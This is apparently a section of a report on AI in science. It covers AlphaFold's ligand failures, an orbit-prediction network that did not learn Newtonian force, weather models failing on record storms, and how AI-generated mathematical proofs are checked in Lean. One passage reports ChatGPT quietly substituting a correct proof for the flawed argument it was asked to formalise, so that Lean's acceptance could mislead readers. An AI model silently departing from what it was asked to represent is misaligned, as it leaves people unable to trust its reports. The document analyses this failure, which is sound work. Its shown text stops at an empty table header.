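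The independent check came from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not released, or are still measuring. Entrants therefore can't adjust their predictions to fit the answers. They typically have three weeks to reply, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a summed ranking score of 244.0, and the runner-up had 92.1. *Where to From Here?* reports that about 70 per cent of AlphaFold 2's models scored above 90 out of 100 on the contest's main measure of accuracy, which made them about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. An overview of the 2024 contest, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, describes the problem for single chains as largely solved since CASP14.

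By 2026 much of the work had moved elsewhere. In May, Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* on ESMFold2, a program whose open atlas of predicted structures is far larger than AlphaFold's. According to Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, DeepMind has since disbanded the team, which had largely accomplished its task. At CASP17 in Rome, a Chinese team took first place in several categories, including single chains and groups of proteins that bind to each other. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reported that the team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best of their candidate structures.

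### The final shape and the way to it

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli), a DeepMind scientist credits AlphaFold with "solving the grand challenge of protein folding". This is true if the challenge is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which is what Lupas and many other biologists mean by the protein folding problem. But one can also ask how the chain folds into that shape.

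Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that a protein can't find its folded shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. An explanation of folding would describe which parts come together first, which forces pull them together and why the process sometimes goes wrong. AlphaFold instead predicts where the atoms end up, and the steps by which it refines its prediction need not resemble how a protein folds.

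Biologists once hoped that a single method would show both what shape a protein takes and how it folds. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that introduced AlphaFold 2, describes two research programmes. One simulated the physical forces on the atoms. A successful simulation would have shown how the protein folds as well as its final shape, but even for medium-sized proteins it needed too much computation and a more accurate model of the physics than anyone had. The other used evolutionary history and the shapes of related proteins. AlphaFold succeeded largely by getting more out of this evolutionary and structural evidence, so biologists could learn the shapes of proteins without learning how they fold.

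### Changing the chemistry

Newer programs also predict how a protein binds a smaller molecule, called a *ligand*, which is how many drugs work. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of ligands within two ångströms (a fifth of a nanometre) of their measured position, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier program of its kind.

Masters and colleagues tested whether such programs predict a ligand's position from the physics that holds it in place or from patterns in known structures. For ordinary proteins, both usually lead to the same prediction, so the team altered the proteins to change the physics while keeping most of the sequence the same. They then ran AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on the altered proteins.

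One of the proteins, CDK2, binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in a pocket of the protein help to hold it there. The team replaced the eleven amino acids nearest to the ATP in three different ways. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay bound:

| Replacement for the eleven amino acids | ATP bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four programs |
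|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All left it there |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two left it there; two shifted it but kept it close |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All left it in or near its original position |

The glycine test is weak evidence against the programs, since even the simulation kept the ATP in place almost half the time. The other two tests are stronger evidence. In several of the predictions, atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible. The team did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the comparison depends on the simulations, but basic physics is enough to show that a pocket full of bulky rings has no room for ATP.

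They then repeated the three tests with AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of 285 proteins with their ligands. AlphaFold 3 put the ligand in the same place after the change in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly. The confidence score was little help in detecting this. Among predictions scoring above 80, 42 to 52 per cent still had the ligand in its original position, compared with 78 per cent before any change.

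The programs did respond to some changes. When the team blocked the places where a sugar forms bonds with its protein, one program moved the sugar away at the first change, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. AlphaFold 3 also shifted ATP partway out of its pocket after the team replaced the molecule's negative charges with three positive ones. It had evidently learned some regularities of chemistry, but often not enough to keep it from placing molecules in the familiar pocket.

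Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because an altered protein still resembles the same relatives, so a search for similar sequences and templates probably returns the same results as before, and the program receives nearly the same information. A chemist who knows that the positive charges hold the ATP in place can tell that removing them will loosen it. This ability is part of understanding why a ligand binds, and the programs' accuracy on unaltered proteins is little evidence that they have it.

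### A model trained on planetary orbits

There is no known short law for working out a protein's shape, so it is hard to say exactly what a protein model has failed to learn. There is such a law for the motion of planets, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's mechanics.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets orbiting a sun according to Newton's laws, but left out the planets' small pull on each other. They recorded the planets' positions every week for half the systems and every six months for the other half. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict each position from the earlier ones.

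The model's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, which means they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet would not move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

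F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network some examples of this force and trained it to predict the rest. If it had been using something like Newton's mechanics to predict positions, a few examples should have been enough. For the planets of our own solar system they gave it 1 per cent of the forces, and its predictions for the others were poor.

They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. To see what law its answers implied, they used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including

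F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

None of the five equations contains both masses, and three leave out the distance, so the pull on a planet would be the same however far it was from its sun. The task was feasible, because symbolic regression recovered Newton's law all five times when Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities.

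They also tried three general-purpose language models from 2025, giving each the full orbit of a planet and ten values of the force without saying what the values measured. These models had been trained on text that includes physics, but most of their predictions of the force at the other points were also poor.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board had the same legal moves as the real one. Its original training had not required it to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. Similarly, a network can accurately predict the rest of an orbit without working out the force, if it has another way to find the next position.

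### Kepler's pattern and Newton's law

Astronomers could predict the motions of the planets before Newton explained them. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. He also found that the square of a planet's period, in years, equals the cube of its average distance from the sun, in multiples of the earth's distance. A planet four times as far from the sun as the earth is therefore takes eight years to complete an orbit, because 8² = 4³.

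The moon goes round the earth at 0.00257 times the earth's distance from the sun. Kepler's rule would give it a period of a little over an hour. One could fit a new rule to the moon, but the earth has only one moon, so there would be nothing left to predict. Under Newton's law, the period is also inversely proportional to the square root of the mass of the central body. The sun is about 333,000 times as heavy as the earth, so the moon's period should be about 577 times as long as Kepler's rule suggests. That comes to 27 days, which is correct.

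Kepler's rule describes a pattern among the planets, which Newton's law explains. Newton's law also applies to moons, comets and satellites because it includes the quantities that differ from one case to another. The formula cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) would not even work from one of Vafa's samples of solar systems to the next.

The failure was avoidable. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace it partly to how Vafa and colleagues represented positions, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own label. The network had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring places, and it did so only roughly. Without reliable distances, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They also added small random errors to the earlier positions during training so that the network would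 learn to handle its own errors.

They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. If it has only the last two, it can get the next one from this approximation:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The only unknown is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. When the network was given two earlier positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force from the numbers inside it almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With a hundred positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The network was fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing it, much as Kepler might have done.

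The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because small errors in individual positions mattered less. A scientist who kept only the most accurate network would therefore have discarded the one that calculated forces. Liu and colleagues worked with a simpler problem than Vafa's, in which every sun had the same mass, and they knew which quantities to look for. Someone studying a system with unknown laws would have neither advantage.

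### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Conventional forecasting programs solve physical equations for the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn from past records how the weather at one time leads to the weather a few hours later. On average, the AI models now match or beat the conventional programs, and they need far less computation to make a forecast. Researchers can test how well the patterns a model has learned apply to storms stronger than any it was trained on by leaving the strongest storms out of the training data.

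Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI model FourCastNet on records from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed all records containing tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or above, on a scale of 1 to 5. For another, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept those storms, so that any difference would not be due to having less data. They tested both on twenty Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

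The version trained with the strong storms forecast the strengthening of the new ones fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without them forecast ordinary weather and storm paths just as well, but its storms almost stopped strengthening soon after they passed the intensity of the strongest storm in its training data. If a storm was already stronger than that when the forecast started, the model predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee reached Category 5 in 2023, but this version forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign of an error.

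Removing the strong storms from only one ocean did much less harm. A version trained without strong Western Pacific storms could still forecast some of them, because it had learned from storms in other oceans. The many deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, because different physical processes drive them. FourCastNet could therefore generalize from strong cyclones in one region to those in another, but not from weak cyclones to strong ones.

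A real storm gave a similar result. In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in twelve hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33. Two AI models had forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute this success to storms of the same type elsewhere in the training data, some of them at least as heavy. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from lighter rain. The evidence is less direct than for FourCastNet, because retraining these models from scratch without the heavier storms would have been too expensive.

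Physical equations are more reliable in new conditions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional physics-based program with several AI models on local heat, cold or wind that broke the record for that month. Most of the AI models were more accurate on ordinary days, but the conventional program was more accurate on the records at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

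Some weaknesses of AI weather models have nothing to do with the lack of a theory. The models forecast storms that were too weak, partly because the global records they learned from blur a storm's strongest winds. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as global records. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the leading conventional global system, and it predicted wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model. But its training data included many of the strongest storms on record, so these results don't show how well it would forecast a stronger one.

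Newer models may also have learned some of the physics. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that two of them still underestimated peak winds in 2025 but reproduced how wind and pressure depend on each other in a storm.

### Whether prediction is enough

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman defended prediction as a scientific goal in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Most of his colleagues began by assuming a fairly simple model of how their data had arisen. Breiman preferred methods that treat the process as unknown and aim to predict new data accurately. If a simple model predicts badly, he argued, conclusions drawn from it may be wrong, and scientists can learn more about the process from a complicated model that predicts well.

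AlphaFold supports the first part of this argument. Physical theory was easier to understand but could not predict proteins' shapes, and biologists can use an accurate shape without knowing how the protein folded. The orbit experiment is a problem for the second part, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly but the forces it implied were nonsense. Breiman himself had described the reason, the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. A defender of Breiman could reasonably say that scientists interested in forces should test predictions of forces. But they first have to realise that force is the quantity to test, and Newton needed a theory to realise that.

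In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a model whose inner workings scientists can't follow can still help people understand the world, if enough evidence connects the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it is a greater obstacle to understanding than the model's opacity, which is commonly thought to prevent it.

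This fits AlphaFold fairly well. Its predictions of shape are supported by blind contests and by the known link between how a protein evolves and which of its parts touch when it folds. The evidence counts against its predictions about altered binding pockets. The network is equally opaque in both cases, so opacity can't explain why one prediction deserves more trust than the other. Vafa and colleagues also found the fault in their network by examining only its answers. Avantika Gori, who helped test two AI weather models on about 200 storms, said in Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* that systematic evaluation is especially important because researchers often can't see how such models reach their predictions.

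But looking inside a model can be one of the best ways to get the evidence Sullivan asks for. Liu and colleagues learned which of their networks calculated forces by examining the numbers inside them. Evidence that a model represents something correctly can help people understand only what the model represents, so a strong link between a model and a protein's final shape still doesn't explain how the protein folds.

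In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that researchers who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. Researchers may also think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or believe a tool is objective when it reflects the choices and data behind it.

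Someone who saw only the R² of 0.9999 could easily have fallen for the first of these illusions and concluded that the orbit network had discovered gravity. The phrase "solving protein folding" can lead to a similar mistake about AlphaFold, although specialists usually know which problem they mean. A biologist might also come to favour proteins with many known relatives, because AlphaFold does well on them, without noticing how much this leaves out. Messeri and Crockett's article is a warning based on what psychologists and others know about how people overrate their knowledge. It does not measure how many scientists make these mistakes, and the tests by Masters, Vafa and their colleagues show that some scientists are looking for them.

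### Testing what the models suggest

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede argues that scientists can use opaque models without having to trust them. He distinguishes between finding a hypothesis and justifying it. If a model draws attention to a promising idea and scientists then confirm it by other means, the model's opacity does no harm, because the justification doesn't depend on the model. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a similar proposal by Krenn and colleagues, in which AI can be a source of inspiration without being an agent of understanding.

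Drug researchers already use AlphaFold in this way. They search by computer for molecules that might fit a predicted structure, then test the most promising ones in the laboratory. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that such searches found about as many new ligands as searches based on measured structures, and that the ligands were about as good. Earlier comparisons with known results had suggested that the predicted structures would do worse. The laboratory tests settled the question without anyone having to know how AlphaFold had arrived at the structures. By this standard, the orbit network would be a poor guide but not a dangerous one, since anyone who checked its force laws against a second sample would reject them.

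Duede's argument does not cover predictions that people have to act on before they can test them. If a model predicts that a hurricane will reach a city in three days, the only independent confirmation may come too late. Laboratories also cannot measure every structure in an atlas of predictions. In these cases people rely on the model's record, which *computational reliabilists* consider a sufficient reason for belief if the process is reliable enough. But a record is good evidence only about cases like those in it, and FourCastNet's good record on ordinary weather did not indicate how it would fail on Hurricane Lee.

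Even when independent tests are possible, they take time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. If AI makes hypotheses much easier to come up with but not to test, untested ideas will accumulate.

An explanation can help a scientist who can test only a few of these ideas choose among them, by giving a reason to expect one to work and another to fail. Without an explanation, the obvious guide is the model's own confidence, but AlphaFold 3 often remained confident about ligands in pockets that could no longer hold them.

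## OpenAI's 722 papers and the gap between a paper and its checked code

A proof assistant can check a new theorem in hours once a person or a program has written the proof in its language, whereas a prediction about a protein has to be tested in a laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased AI model, too many for anyone to check quickly by reading. The papers gave full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed to have solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent.

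About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. The day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three that had no code. Retraction Watch explains in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. An attempt to formalise the argument would very probably have exposed the error, because a proof assistant rejects a step that doesn't follow. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired fourteen other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

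The papers with code are safer to rely on, but only for the statements the code proves. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that those formal statements matched the original problems.

### Buzzard's four questions

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret the claim that a proof "is checked in Lean" on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions:

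1. Does the formal statement say what the paper says?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

His example for the first question is the trap Klowden and Tao described, a version of Fermat's last theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but rejects any attempted proof, so the mistake shows up as soon as someone tries to prove it.

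A misstatement that happens to be provable is more dangerous. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) construct an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and r as 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so any claim about r is meaningless. But Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A reader has to know this convention and realise that the set is empty to notice the problem.

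Buzzard found a simpler kind of mismatch in OpenAI's release. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, so that theorem still depends on the written argument. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this corollary an impressive achievement. He stresses that OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, and his impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete.

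Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, he first isolated the code from the rest of his computer in case it deleted his files. His computer then ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

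Code can also compile without proving its main statement. Lean lets an author write *sorry* in place of a missing proof, or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. Both are useful for unfinished work. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a user can find these gaps automatically. The fourth question is mainly whether the kernel has a bug like the one behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

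Computers can therefore do most of the work on the last three questions, but the first needs someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to say. In November Buzzard wrote that people had not yet answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, objected to treating the problems as solved on the day of the release. His objection applies even to papers with complete code, since nobody could have compared so many statements with their code in a day.

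### The written Navier–Stokes proof and the checked one

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. This became an issue with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, announced on 8 September. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a solution break down in finite time, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. The Navier–Stokes problem usually means the version without such a force, and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

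The written proof is 166 pages long. Soon after the announcement, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* noted that nobody had publicly said they had read it all. Readers could still rely on the Lean check, which, according to Scientific American, "all but guarantees its correctness".

Bastounis and colleagues object that the check guarantees the theorem but not the written argument. An AI system that formalises a proof typically uses the written version as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it, so the final code does not have to follow the original reasoning. If the written proof contains a false step, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

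They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT instead wrote a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

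They then describe two places where OpenAI's paper and code differ. One is a lemma about solving an equation on a torus, which bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of the given function. The paper uses derivatives of that function up to order m + 4, while the Lean version uses them up to order m + 5. The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, where |k| is the length of the pair. Such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is greater than 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses an exponent of 4, which requires one more derivative. This makes its lemma weaker, but still strong enough for the final theorem. The paper's short argument for the stronger bound looks sound, so this mismatch doesn't suggest an error.

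The other difference is in the proof that two solutions to the same problem must have the same velocity. The paper cites a known theorem to bound one effect of the pressure, and this bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. In the Lean version, the bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, because the proof uses an easier result instead of that theorem.

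*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* undermines the paper as an account of what Lean checked, but Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but both examples concern intermediate steps.

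They go too far in writing that the correctness of the formal proof gives no information about the written one. Where the two proofs share a step, Lean's check supports that step in both, but nobody has established how many steps they share. The differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse part of the argument or understand why the fluid's speed becomes infinite. A mathematician who needs the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the code for it, and the version written for people is not the one that Lean checked.

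### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Another dispute was over the formal proof itself. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, and mathematicians can construct an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group. Different groups often have the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen for groups with two technical properties, called ICC and property (T). On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample, an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and all have the same algebra. It was one of ten results that OpenAI's model had proved and then formalised in Lean.

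J. L. Nielsen replied that the disproof was invalid. According to an abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's code, found two independent reasons why it failed, and formalised both obstructions in Lean without using *sorry*. Nielsen concluded that the conjecture "remains open."

If both sets of code are valid, the theorems they prove can't contradict each other, unless Lean itself is inconsistent. So either OpenAI's formal statement doesn't mean what OpenAI says it means, or Nielsen's obstructions don't apply to OpenAI's groups. Compiling both again wouldn't show which, so someone has to read the definitions.

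The conjecture has other counterexamples, so Nielsen was wrong that it remains open. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, found a pair of different groups with the same algebra. Zhou worked independently of OpenAI, but with help from one of its public models. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, also gives an explicit pair. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics maintained by AI, lists a formalisation of Zhou's counterexample that proves the result only under stated assumptions.

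These pairs do not show whether OpenAI's own construction works. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined the available reviews of the ten results. The only review of this one had judged the main construction sound, and the published code contained no *sorry* in the principal theorem. This evidence favours OpenAI, but it does not resolve Nielsen's two objections. The objections matter because Sorin Popa had asked whether only finitely many groups of this kind can share an algebra. MathWorld records OpenAI's infinite family as showing that the answer is no, which a single pair can't show.

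Objections can also fail because of a faulty translation. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an early audit of another of the ten results reported what looked like a serious error. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar over one symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection would have been reasonable for the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it after checking the original page.

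### How much there is to read

Someone has to understand the statement of a checked theorem even if nobody understands the proof. For some results this is easy. A 19-line program wrote the clauses for the Pythagorean triples problem, and the formal four-colour theorem depends on about 140 lines of definitions. Other statements use concepts that are not yet in Mathlib, the library of Lean mathematics that human experts have checked. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 additional lines just to say what the conjecture is.

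The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. According to Buzzard, a reader would have to check the definitions in about 5,600 of those lines. They include the definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the list's infinite families. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He writes that Axiom's proof of the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

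That is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of a sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would usually be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could let extra groups onto the list, which would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

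Using another AI system to make the comparison has not been reliable so far. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It relied mainly on AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. All of the code compiled, and Meta reported that it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book. But Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a single formalised statement in that book without a fatal error.

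The people best able to judge whether a theorem is stated correctly often can't read the code. In one of its October papers, OpenAI claims that the Partition Principle, a statement in set theory, does not imply the axiom of choice, a basic assumption about infinite sets. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist who had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution, found the paper unclear and muddled. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) adds that he did not look at the Lean code because he knows little about using Lean and the code was enormous.

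Authors can make the comparison easier by stating exactly what they have formalised. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that matches statements in the paper to theorems in its code, followed by a list of what the code leaves out. It also notes that one formal definition requires a number to be at least 7, where the paper requires only 5. The difference doesn't matter, because the number is larger than 7 in every case the paper uses.

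Such a table would also be useful for the six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that OpenAI dated 4 December. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, while the papers claim that there are infinitely many. One exception disproves the conjecture, so checked code supports the disproof, but the claim of infinitely many exceptions still depends on the written papers.

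## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis as checked Lean code, without a paper. He had made it with Claude, the company's AI model. Within a day, other people had checked the proof thoroughly enough that the hypothesis now counts as a theorem, but two weeks later they were still trying to work out why it is true.

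### What the hypothesis says about primes

The hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which takes a number s and adds up infinitely many terms:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying one factor of 1/(1 − 1/p^s) for each prime p gives the same total (Dunn, 2026, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*). At s = 2 the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 are 4/3, 9/8, 25/24 and 49/48, and their product is already about 1.595. The two methods agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians can therefore learn about the primes by studying the zeta function.

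In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function for complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1 and a is the real part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann thought it very likely that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. He did not pursue a proof.

The zeros determine how irregular the primes are. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Each zero adds a wave to this error, and the wave from a zero with real part a grows roughly like x^a, where x is the number up to which primes are counted. Any zero off Riemann's line has a mirror image on the other side, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. At x = 10^20, the partner's wave would be about a hundred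 times as high as the wave from a comparable zero on the line. If all the zeros are on the line, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this is the best possible bound on the error.

Alpöge's code also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis for relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions, which give each term a weight that depends on a remainder. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example based on division by 4. Numbers with remainder 1 have weight 1, those with remainder 3 have weight −1, and even numbers have weight 0. The generalized hypothesis implies that the number of primes with each remainder also stays within about the square root of x of its estimate.

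### Code without a paper

Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The note describes some of the ideas but does not contain the proof. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and did not want to publish an enormous, unreadable document.

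He also said the written version had passed 250,000 pages, a figure that many reports repeated. Three days later he admitted that it was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge as saying that he had deliberately made the document as long as he could, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway.

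The proof came from months of work by Alpöge with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He was less expert than Claude in some of the mathematics it used, so he could not explain all of the proof, even though he knew it better than anyone else.

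### The certification of 21 November

The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the result by answering Buzzard's four questions.

They began with the formal statement, which Alpöge had not written. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported on it more than a year earlier. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, a convention that also makes it easy to misstate Fermat's last theorem. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one.

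Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof file. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, published his logs. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that his 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means the code did not use *sorry* or assume anything extra.

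To check that the code proved the right statement, the community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this file with the theorem in Alpöge's code and confirmed that the statements were identical.

That left the question of whether the proof was valid. Several checkers went through it, and Sutherland recorded these results on the day of the release:

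| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
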